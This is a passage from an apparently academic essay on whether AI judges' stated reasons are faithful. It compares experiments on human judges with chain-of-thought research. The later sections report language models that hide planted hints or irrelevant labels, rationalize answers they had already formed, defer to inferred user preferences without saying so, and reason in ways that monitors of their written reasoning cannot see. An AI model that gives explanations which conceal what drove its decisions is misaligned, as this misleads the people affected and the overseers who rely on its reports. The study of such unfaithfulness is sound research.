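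Ebrahimi Afrouzi also considers the objection that human judges may not know their own reasons. He thinks this would discredit human courts without making AI judges any better. That is a good reply to someone who wants to replace judges with machines, but it does not answer the narrower claim that unfaithfulness is no *additional* defect in a machine. He concedes that a human judge's written rationale may also have played no part in the decision, for all an observer can tell. He also finds it hard to explain why juries, which give no reasons, are acceptable, and suggests that his argument may have to be limited to trials without juries.

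### The judge who tosses a coin

Suppose a judge tosses a coin to decide whether to accept the tenant's late appeal, gets heads and accepts it. The judge then writes an excellent opinion citing the tenant's hospital stay and never mentions the coin. If all that matters is whether the stated reasons justify the decision, nothing has gone wrong.

A Virginia judge did something similar openly. *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. James Michael Shull* (Keenan, 2007) describes a hearing at which two parents could not agree on who would get the better part of a holiday with their child. Judge Shull twice tossed a coin in court to settle it. He said he had wanted to encourage the parents to work it out themselves, and to show them that his own award "would be as random as a coin toss". He added that neither parent had objected. He later conceded that tossing the coin was wrong,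 and the Supreme Court of Virginia removed him from office.

The case shows little about how a court would discipline a judge for a coin toss alone, because this court was also dealing with graver charges. Shull had twice had a woman lower her trousers in the courtroom so that he could look at a wound, and he had improperly telephoned a hospital about her evidence. Unlike the imagined judge, he was also open about the coin. Everyone in the room saw what decided the matter, so his account of his grounds was faithful, but the coin was still not an acceptable ground. According to AP's *Judge Booted for Flipping Coin to Decide* (2007), Keenan wrote that public confidence depends on trust that judges "will fairly resolve the disputes". A judge who tossed a coin secretly would abuse that trust more than one who did it openly.

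By secretly flipping a coin, the judge wrongs the tenant even though she wins. If the coin had landed tails, she would have lost with the same hospital record, and the judge could have sent her an equally polished refusal. None of the stated reasons affected the decision. The hearing was pointless too, since nothing she or the landlord proved could have changed the result.

A defender of Volokh can answer that his competition would expose a judge who tossed a coin, because about half the results in easy cases would be wrong and no opinion would persuade a panel of experts otherwise. That works if the judge always tosses a coin, but not if the judge does it only when the arguments are evenly balanced and the panel would accept either result. In those cases a coin even has an advantage over hidden grounds such as a judge's sympathies, or a model's response to some detail of the file that happens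 to correlate with ethnicity. Both make the parties' arguments irrelevant, but the hidden grounds can also favour charming tenants or disfavour people of a particular ethnicity.

### Good opinions for both sides

How many cases look balanced depends partly on who writes the opinions. A language model told to refuse the tenant's appeal might write that she had nine days at home before she went into hospital, that good cause must account for the whole period, and that landlords need to know when a dispute is over. If it is told to admit the appeal, it will write about the five days she spent in hospital just before the deadline. If experienced judges find the two opinions equally convincing, both results satisfy Volokh's formula. The choice between them must then rest on something else, which readers won't find in either opinion.

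Volokh could reply that an opinion passes only if it persuades the evaluators, and nobody can be persuaded of both results at once. But the parties receive only one of the opinions, and even people who read both may not be reliable judges. *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (Re 2024) suggests that they might just agree with whichever they read first, or last.

Re, another American law professor, argues that legal systems have always depended on persuasive argument being scarce. Lawyers take years to train, and it has been expensive to argue well against straightforward law. He predicts that AI will be able to write an opinion for "virtually any conclusion in a contested case", and that the public will know it. The effect on readers can be put as a ratio. How much a convincing opinion tells them about whether the outcome is right depends on

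$$\frac{P(\text{convincing opinion} \mid \text{right outcome})}{P(\text{convincing opinion} \mid \text{wrong outcome})}.$$

Suppose a court can write a convincing opinion for nine in ten right outcomes but only three in ten wrong ones. The ratio of these rates is three, so a convincing opinion triples the odds that the outcome is right. If a model can write a convincing opinion for 99 in 100 outcomes, right or wrong, the ratio is one, and readers can't infer anything about whether the outcome is right from a convincing opinion. These numbers are invented, and Re's essay is a forecast without measurements. But the ratio must fall if AI makes wrong outcomes easier to defend and does little for right ones, which were already easy to defend.

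Making persuasive reasons easy to produce also weakens the check that Frank and Sedley described, in which a judge who can't write up a conclusion abandons it. Re expects judges to abandon fewer drafts when a machine can always find something plausible to say. This applies to human judges who draft with AI as well as to AI judges, so it gives no reason to prefer either. But it makes it harder to argue that good reasons are enough, whoever gives them.

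Re also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which the law would require a neutrally tested AI tool to write a dissent in every case and circulate it before the court decides. Judges would have to face the best argument against their intended result, and if the court published the dissent, the public could see whether the judges had distorted the law. The landlord in the tenant's case would learn from the dissent how close he had come to winning, but not why the court had ruled against him.

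A good opinion can justify a result however the judge arrived at it, provided the law supports only that result. But if the law supports either result, good reasons are available for both, and who wins depends on the judge's actual grounds for choosing between them. Re raises the possibility that contested cases, particularly on appeal, are almost always of this second kind, since people have little reason to litigate when the answer is clear.

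## How far are human judges' stated reasons rationalizations?

Premise 1 of the parity argument is that judges' stated reasons often do not report their actual grounds. Many of the experiments cited for it show only that irrelevant facts influence judges. Suppose a judge awards more damages because a lawyer mentioned a large number. The decision is biased, but if nobody asked the judge to explain it, it is not evidence about whether judges explain themselves truthfully. Stated reasons can also be unfaithful when the decision is sound, for example when a judge follows a precedent without saying so because the rules forbid citing it. A direct test therefore has to examine both the outcome and the written reasons.

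### How well people explain their own choices

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described a stall where 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet none mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. The result is most relevant to cases where the law supports either outcome, because the shoppers also had no good reason to prefer one pair.

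The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions and that people reason afterwards, largely to convince others. He drew on interviews in which people heard about an adult brother and sister who slept together once, used contraception, told nobody and came to no harm. Many condemned them, cited dangers that the story had ruled out, and kept to their verdict when the interviewer pointed this out. If those dangers had been their real reasons, the correction should have changed some minds. But Haidt also accepted that other people's arguments can change someone's intuitions, and judges hear such arguments from both sides in court.

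In the choice-blindness experiment with switched photographs, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found that 120 participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had chosen. After these interviews, participants noticed 80% of the switches. So people can remember much more about a choice than their first explanation suggests. But recognizing the wrong photograph is easier than knowing what made the face they chose attractive, and judges are not interviewed this way before they write an opinion.

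These results may not carry over to courts. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (Holste and Spamann, 2025), a review of the experiments on judges, concluded that lay people behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks.

### Biased decisions without reasons

In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 US magistrate judges for anchoring, the tendency of a number to pull later estimates towards it. The judges read about a badly injured accident victim and said how much they would award. Some also read that the defendant had asked the court to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. The request was hopeless, but the judges who read about it awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 for the others.

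Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, found the same tendency among judges from seven countries. They gave the judges an example sentence of 10, 25 or 40 years, then asked them to sentence a war criminal. Judges given longer examples tended to choose longer sentences, a relationship that was weak but unlikely to be due to chance. Sympathy can also affect judges. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, gave judges short case summaries and found that changing legally irrelevant facts about the litigants changed the rulings.

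None of this is direct evidence for premise 1, because the judges did not have to justify their figures or rulings in writing. We can only guess what they would have written, though an anchored judge would probably not write "I was influenced by the $75,000".

### A war-crimes appeal before federal judges

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, asked 32 US federal judges to imagine sitting on the appeals chamber of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each judge had about 50 minutes with the briefs, the agreed facts, the trial judgment, the tribunal's statute and one precedent, and then voted and sketched reasons in a paragraph.

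The defendant was a general who had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was killing civilians. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting war crimes. Both sides agreed that he had not directed his help specifically at the crimes, so the appeal depended on whether the law required such direction for a conviction.

The researchers independently varied the defendant and the precedent that each judge received. Some judges got Vuković, a Serb who had told the trial court that he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Others got Horvat, a Croat who had expressed deep regret and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. Remorse can affect a sentence, but it has no bearing on whether someone aided a crime. One precedent, *Šainović*, rejected the requirement of specific direction, which hurt the defendant. The other,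 *Vasiljević*, included it in a definition, which helped him. Neither was binding, because the earlier cases differed in important ways. Law professors the researchers surveyed expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

Their *Online Appendix* prints every judge's vote and reasons. Counting the votes as the judges entered them gives these numbers of affirmed convictions:

| Defendant | *Šainović* (against him) | *Vasiljević* (for him) | Total |
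|---|---|---|---|
| Vuković, unsympathetic | 7 of 7 | 6 of 8 | 13 of 15 |
| Horvat, sympathetic | 4 of 11 | 3 of 6 | 7 of 17 |
| Total | 11 of 18 | 9 of 14 | 20 of 32 |

The judges affirmed 87% of Vuković's convictions and 41% of Horvat's. The precedent made no detectable difference, with 61% affirming when it favoured conviction and 64% when it favoured acquittal. Three judges seem to have pressed the wrong button, since they gave reasons for the opposite result. Correcting their votes narrows the gap between the defendants from 45 to 40 points.

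In their written reasons, 20 of the 32 judges discussed the precedent, and none gave the defendant's character as a ground. Only one mentioned Horvat's remorse, and that judge dismissed it and affirmed the conviction. The others wrote about the statute, the general's knowledge, his distance from the crimes and the danger of criminalizing ordinary military aid. The defendant's character influenced the judges as a group, but their reasons did not disclose it.

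The precedent looks like an idle reason, and the opinions show how flexibly judges could use it. Of the judges given Vuković and *Šainović*, five discussed the precedent and all five followed it. Of those given Vuković and *Vasiljević*, which was more helpful to the defendant, six discussed the precedent and only one followed it. One judge rejected the remark about specific direction in *Vasiljević* as dicta, meaning a comment the earlier court did not need to decide its case. Another called the contrary remark in *Šainović* dicta too, but wanted to make it binding law. Both affirmed Vuković's conviction. Judges did have a respectable legal basis for treating the two precedents differently, since the *Šainović* court had examined the issue at length and the *Vasiljević* court had mentioned it in passing. A judge may also have had two sufficient grounds, as in the example of the hospital stay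 and the postal strike. One who already read the statute as not requiring specific direction would have affirmed without *Šainović*, and might still have cited it in good faith.

The experiment also did not show that the legal arguments were pretexts. A judge who disliked Vuković may have found the prosecution's reading of the statute more convincing for that reason, but would have acquitted him without that argument. The stated reason would then be one of the judge's actual grounds, and the opinion would be incomplete rather than false. Frank described this process when he wrote that sympathy affects which witnesses a judge believes. No judge decided the appeal twice, so nobody can say which of the 32 opinions were incomplete in this way.

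*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 of the federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. The students' votes followed the law and showed no association with sympathy comparable to the judges'. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated the experiment on a language model.

### Precedents that judges follow and do not cite

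Chinese judges left a different influence, precedent, out of their stated reasons. China's Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, apart from a small official set of Guiding Cases. In surveys, most Chinese judges have said that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their decisions. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) gave the war-crimes appeal to 48 judges in Zhejiang province and added a much stronger precedent. This precedent was the tribunal's acquittal in the real case on which the experiment was based, with the names and some details disguised.

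Four of the ten judges who got this precedent affirmed the conviction, compared with 32 of the 38 who got one of the weaker precedents. The judges also spent three times as long reading the precedent as reading the statute. Yet only 14 of the 48 mentioned the precedent in their reasons, and the effect was about the same when the researchers left those 14 out.

This is direct evidence of unfaithful reasons, although nothing improper decided the case. The judges seem to have relied on a sound legal consideration and omitted it because their legal system discourages them from mentioning it. But as Liu and colleagues point out, when judges follow precedent without saying so, only specialized lawyers can recognize the pattern and use it, which disadvantages litigants who can't afford them.

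The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem, because it depends heavily on ten judges. The researchers also identified seven judges whose reasons did not respond properly to the law or the facts. Excluding those seven raises the affirmance rate under the strong precedent from 40% to 50% and makes chance a more plausible explanation of the difference.

The American judges cited precedents that had no detectable effect on their votes, while the Chinese judges didn't cite one that apparently affected theirs. Both groups wrote the kind of opinion their legal system expects. In either country, therefore, whether an opinion cites precedents isn't a reliable sign of whether they influenced the decision.

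### Writing reasons before and after the verdict

If judges compose their reasons after deciding, asking them to write first might produce different decisions. Liu tested this with Chinese judges in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016). In one case, a poor man taking his pregnant wife to hospital by motorcycle had injured somebody, and the law required him to pay more compensation than he could easily afford. Of 44 judges who gave the verdict before their reasons, 14 ordered full compensation. Of 37 who wrote their reasons first, 24 did. If these rates hold generally, the order must have changed the outcome for about a third of judges, so writing out reasons can influence a verdict that is still open.

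In another experiment, with 145 judges, Liu studied the role of sympathy. In their case, a woman chased three robbers in her car and hit their motorcycle, and one of them later died. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence and, if not, what sentence to impose. Some also learned that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken as an official, for which she would face a separate trial.

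| Procedure | Average sentence without the bribe | Average sentence with the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 0.74 years | 2.04 years |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years |
| Wait at least one minute first | 0.65 years | 0.98 years |

Writing first seems to have removed most of the penalty for the bribe, but each group had only about two dozen judges, and the reduction was only marginally significant. A one-minute wait did almost as well, so writing may have helped by making judges think for longer.

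Liu's experiments measured bias in decisions, not whether a judge who punished the woman for the bribe admitted it. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, took up that problem in further experiments with Chinese judges. They found that irrelevant facts influenced the judges, and that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify the resulting decisions. In the tenant's case, for example, a tribunal that disliked her could read "good cause" narrowly and present this as ordinary interpretation. Their study supports premise 1 more directly because it concerns how judges use the law to justify a result that something else influenced.

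The two findings are compatible. Judges who are still undecided can discover through writing that an intuition is weak, but once committed, they can use their writing skill to defend it. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) found that delegating the writing of reasons, as judges do when a law clerk drafts the opinion, reinforced bias. Liu and Li (2024) suspected that the same would happen when a judge decides, an AI system drafts the reasoning and the judge revises it, but their experiment with real judges gave mixed results.

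### What happened when researchers tried again

The 45-point gap between the two generals shrank to nine points when Spamann and colleagues gave the appeal to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States, including most of the American and Chinese judges from the earlier papers. The affirmance rate was still higher for the unsympathetic defendant, but if character made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The Americans and the Chinese had shown gaps of 45 and 23 points, so the gap in the other five countries was probably very small.

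The precedents had even less effect in the larger sample, about five or six points, which could easily be chance. Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the effect was ten or eleven points, which could also be chance. A citation was therefore at best a weak sign that the precedent had influenced the vote.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, tested a more ordinary dispute. After publicly registering their study plan, they gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy for a party affected the decisions, and at best weak evidence that the applicable law did. In an experiment on ideological bias by Dan Kahan and colleagues (2016), judges largely agreed on how to read ambiguous statutes, whatever their politics.

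The car accident study weakens the claim that judges regularly conceal their sympathies, but it doesn't show that their stated reasons are faithful. Holste and Spamann describe the measured effect of law as puzzlingly weak, and they warn against assuming that law explains whatever sympathy and other biases don't. Most of the variation between judges in these experiments remains unexplained, and it could come from honest disagreement about the law or from influences that nobody has tested.

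The laboratory also differs from a court in ways that could affect both decisions and reasons. The judges in the war-crimes appeal were anonymous, faced no risk of reversal and worked with unfamiliar law. One federal judge wrote that the outcome "could have been completely different" with the usual time for review. More time might reduce the influence of a defendant's character, as the one-minute wait did in Liu's experiment, but it would also let a judge who was still influenced write a more convincing opinion. A paragraph typed on a tablet has less room for secondary considerations than a published judgment, so some omissions may reflect only brevity. But brevity hardly explains why so many judges mentioned a precedent but not the defendant's character.

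### How often, in which cases and about which factors

In many cases the stated legal reason clearly affects the outcome. Spamann and colleagues cite *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), in which the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage. Every American court then followed it, including courts that had previously decided the other way. A judge on one of those courts who cited *Obergefell* was giving a real reason for the decision, even if fear of reversal was another. The war-crimes appeal is a poor guide to such cases because the researchers deliberately chose a question on which judges could disagree.

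Liu also found that judges respond to facts that the law tells them to consider. In a theft case, some of the 145 judges learned that the defendant had recently served a prison term for theft, which Chinese law treats as grounds for a longer sentence. Those who decided at once gave him 4.25 years on average, compared with 3.20 years from judges who had not learned of the earlier conviction. The difference was about the same when judges wrote reasons first. So an opinion that cited the earlier conviction would have given a real reason for the longer sentence.

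For closer cases, the experiments allow a rough estimate. Let $a$ be the affirmance rate for the unsympathetic defendant and $b$ the rate for the sympathetic one. The share of judges $d$ whose vote depended on which defendant they got must satisfy

$$|a-b| \;\le\; d \;\le\; \min(a+b,\; 2-a-b).$$

The lower limit is the observed gap, but the true share can be higher because some judges may react in the opposite direction and cancel others out. The upper limit holds because a judge's vote can depend on the defendant only if the judge would affirm one conviction and reverse the other.

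For the 32 American judges, this gives a share between 45% and 72%. Across the seven countries, where judges affirmed 81% of convictions overall, the share is between 9% and about 38%. These ranges treat the observed rates as exact, but with only 32 judges, the American gap could plausibly be from about 16 to 75 points, and the gap across the seven countries might be zero. Almost no American judge mentioned the defendant's character, so the reasons given for nearly every vote that depended on it left out an actual ground.

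So premise 1 is well supported for some contested and emotionally charged cases, but "often" is too strong for judicial decisions in general. Nobody has measured the rate of rationalization across a court's ordinary caseload, and the car accident experiment suggests that hidden sympathy may be rare in routine disputes between private parties. A large part of that caseload also falls outside the premise because many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons or without any reasons, as Katz and Zamir (2025) note in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*.

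The omissions are clearest for factors that a judge is not supposed to rely on or mention, such as a defendant's character in an appeal about guilt, or precedent in a Chinese judgment. Judges are at least partly aware of such influences. Liu asked the Zhejiang judges whether their feelings about litigants affected their decisions. About 12% answered "never", 61% said only in extreme circumstances, 26% said occasionally, and one judge chose "often". Most of them thus admitted anonymously to an influence that the American judges left out of their reasons.

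## How far do language models' stated reasons depart from what drives their decisions?

A language model can decide the same case many times, with one detail changed each time, whereas each judge decided the war-crimes appeal only once. Researchers have used this to look for influences that models don't disclose and stated reasons that don't affect their decisions. They found that models often give unfaithful reasons. This finding is the evidence about models for premise 3 of the parity argument, which compares them with judges.

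### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers usually look for undisclosed influences by planting a hint in the prompt. They record a model's answer to a question, then ask again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example multiple-choice questions whose right answer always had the same letter. The models then often picked that letter on new questions where it was wrong. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern but argued for whatever answer the model had picked. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested newer models that write a long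 chain of thought before answering, by putting a hint such as "the answer is C" into the prompt. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Frank thought that judges work backward from a conclusion to premises, and a model can do the same. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation ending in 4. Lindsey's team traced its internal computation and found that it had started from the hint and picked an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead to 4. The derivation was therefore a rationalization, even though the model wrote it before its answer.

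A hint can also be an irrelevant label. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from GPT-4o's generation by having them pick the better of two texts and give a short reason. The researchers labelled one text as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text 71 percentage points more often when that text was labelled 2025 than when it was labelled 1950. For GPT-4o the difference was 16 points. Neither model mentioned the date in its reasons.

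Two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, did mention the dates in about half of their reasons when they graded factual answers. The date labels influenced them almost as much on creative writing, but there Gemma 3 never mentioned the dates and Qwen3 did so only 5% of the time. This may be because a recent date is a better reason to trust a factual answer than to prefer a story. If so, these models tend to leave out the influences that would look worst, as the judges in the war-crimes appeal did.

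Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A chain of thought compresses a huge computation into a few paragraphs, so it must leave things out. When they allowed models more computation, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint can change a model's answer by changing the reasoning it writes, even when that reasoning never mentions the hint.

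This resembles the tribunal that believes a likeable tenant's testimony and then relies on it. The stated reasons affected the outcome, but the reader still can't see what tipped the decision. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. The omission still matters to the losing party, because the answer would have been different without the hint.

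### Rationalization without a hint

Ordinary case files don't contain planted hints, so it also matters how often models rationalize without them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and asked each question ten times. A consistent model must answer yes to one and no to the other, but some models tended to give the same answer to both and changed their arguments to fit.

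For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, reasoning correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no again in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. The two questions differed only in the order of the names, which the reasoning never mentioned.

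Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation: different wordings may lead the models to recall different facts. But they could partly detect the lean towards yes or no in the models' internal states before the reasoning began, which suggests that the models reasoned towards a conclusion they had already begun to form.

The share of question pairs counted as unfaithful was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its chain of thought switched on. A pair counted only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, so these figures leave out weaker biases. The questions also had factual answers that a capable model could get right, whereas contested legal cases may have no answer that everyone accepts.

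So Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out the hint about 75% of the time in one study and gave unfaithful reasoning on 0.04% of question pairs in another. The two figures measure different things. The first covers only cases where researchers had supplied an influence, and the second covers every pair, including the great majority where nothing improper affected the answer. Let $f$ be the share of decisions that follow an irrelevant cue, and $d$ the share of those decisions whose reasoning discloses it. The share of all decisions with an undisclosed influence is

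$$u = f(1-d).$$

If a model rarely follows irrelevant cues but seldom discloses those it does follow, $u$ will be low even though $d$ is also low. The low $u$ would reassure a court service, but not a litigant in one of the few cases where the model followed an irrelevant cue without disclosing it.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They tested 15 open models (ones anyone can download and run), including some of the largest. Each model answered questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and also received evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history, and it came either in the user's message or through a tool, as if the model had looked it up.

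When a model's answer matched the user's preference, its reasoning was less likely to record a decision to follow that preference if the model had to infer the preference from raw material, or if the evidence came through a tool. Both patterns held for all 15 models, although the tool effect ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. These results are a bad sign for AI judges, which would often have to work from raw documents they retrieve themselves.

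These rates probably overstate undisclosed influence. The researchers tested every scenario with each of two opposing preferences, and between 43% and 58% of answers matched the preference supplied, so some must have matched by chance. To limit this problem, they counted only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the evidence. They also used another model to label the reasoning. Labels from a second model included more disclosures, but still showed that models disclosed less when the evidence was raw or came through a tool.

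### Reasoning that the answer does not need

Other experiments change the chain of thought itself to find stated reasons that don't affect the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and made it answer at once. In another version, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

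In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning, it arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so the reasoning clearly influenced the answer. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time across this set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of simpler science questions.

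The difference partly reflects how well the model could do without writing out its reasoning. It got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without a chain of thought, but using one raised its algebra score from 28% to 43%. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve its scores, so the benefit did not come just from extra computation. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks, presumably because they needed it less.

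In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small program that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activity, and applied it at successive points in the model's reasoning. They also had a second model read the reasoning up to each point and identify the answer, if any, that the reasoning had reached. If the probe can identify the answer long before the second model can, the first model has in effect settled on it while still writing as though the question were open.

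On an exam that mostly tests recall, the probe was much more accurate than the reader from the beginning, both for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started low and rose gradually during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, it rose at almost the same rate as the reader's, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote. For GPT-OSS, the probe was still somewhat ahead of the reader. The models backtracked or reconsidered in writing mostly in responses where the probe also detected a large shift.

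An AI judge might handle the tenant's late appeal like a recall question, deciding to admit it before writing anything about the hospital. A test that cut the reasoning short would then show that the written reasoning had no effect on the decision, even if the hospital record had led the model to admit the appeal. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning composed after the conclusion can still be faithful.

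Sometimes, though, the description is wrong. Barez and colleagues describe another experiment by Lindsey's team, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method would have given the same correct answer, but the description left out part of what the model had done.

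As models change, their written reasoning may also become a less complete record of how they reach decisions. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model can do some of its reasoning outside sequential text.

### Swapping the law that a model cites

Judicial opinions rest on legal authorities, such as statutes, treaty articles and precedents. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether a model's verdict depends on the authority it names. They instructed seven open models to decide cases and name the law they relied on. The models had 8 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and one had been trained for legal reasoning. Most models decided about thirty cases from each of four datasets.

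One dataset contains cases from the European Court of Human Rights. If prison staff had read a detainee's private medical letters, for example, the researchers would ask a model whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private life. They would then keep the facts the same and ask about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should probably find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3. For contracts, the researchers asked whether a confidentiality agreement contained one obligation and then whether it contained a different one. For US Supreme Court opinions, they asked whether the case was mainly about criminal procedure and then whether it was mainly about economic activity.

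In the fourth dataset, CaseHOLD, the model reads an excerpt from a US decision that cites a precedent and picks the precedent's holding (the legal rule it established) from five options. Here the researchers left the question unchanged and replaced the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe".

The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs, but changing the authority changed their verdicts much less consistently. The table gives the range across models for the main pair of authorities in each dataset.

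| Dataset | What the researchers changed | Verdict changed, all cases | Verdict changed where the right answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Treaty article | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
| US Supreme Court | Subject area | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | Contractual obligation | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| CaseHOLD | Name of the precedent | 0–21.7% | Not applicable |

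The figures for all cases are hard to interpret because two authorities can support the same outcome. If prison staff did nothing wrong, for example, neither article was violated, and a model that applies both correctly will answer no both times. For the confidentiality agreements, the right answers differed in only 12 of 30 cases, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict 40% of the time, slightly less often than the models did.

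The last column is more informative, because a perfect model would score 100% there. However, it rests on few cases, with only 10 to 12 per model for the agreements. Qwen3-8B changed its verdict in 8 of the 12 agreements where it should have, and in 5 of the 18 where it should not. Its verdicts therefore depended somewhat on the obligation, but far from reliably.

Even these failures don't necessarily mean that a cited article played no part in the decision, because a model might really apply both articles but get one of them wrong. If a model decided each question correctly 80% of the time, and its mistakes on the two questions were independent, its verdict would change in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the cases where the right answers differ. The best results in the last column are close to 68%, but the worst are well below it and are harder to explain as ordinary legal mistakes.

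The CaseHOLD result is the weakest evidence that models' stated reasons depart from what drives their decisions, though it looks the most damning. Removing a precedent's name leaves the surrounding discussion and all five possible holdings in place, and a good lawyer could often pick the right holding without the name. The models' low sensitivity to the removal may therefore mean only that the name was redundant. Their high rate of naming the correct authority is also unimpressive, because in the other three datasets the question already contained it and the models usually just repeated it in their opening sentence.

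The experiment's results are also noisy. On the human rights cases, rewording the question alone changed between 13.8% and 23.3% of verdicts. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that the same model can give different answers and explanations on identical input, so a single run is weak evidence about faithfulness. Sadhu and colleagues used one run per case. They tested thirty cases per model, so their estimate of 33.3% for Qwen3-8B on the human rights cases is compatible with anything from about 15% to 52%.

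The study supports the narrower conclusion that a citation in a model's opinion is poor evidence that the cited law affected the verdict. The problem persisted in the 70-billion-parameter model and in the one trained for legal reasoning. But all seven models are small by current standards, and the results may not apply to the strongest models.

### Supplying what the reasons say was missing

If a decision-maker says it rejected an option for lacking some feature, we can test that reason by adding the feature. Rastogi (2026) did this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, using quiz questions that small open models answered from short profiles of films or people. One question asked which film's director had died later, and one model's stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi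 added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film. An unrelated sentence of similar length did not change its choice, so the stated reason did have some bearing on the model's answer to this question.

In the main experiment with three models, adding the missing fact switched the choice to the rejected option more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Three other models showed no clear difference. An irrelevant sentence was more likely to switch a model's choice if it was added to the profile of an option the model had named than to one it had not mentioned. This was the strongest effect, and it was unrelated to the stated reason. In about a third of the rejections that named a specific gap, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact, so anyone who read it could have caught the mistake.

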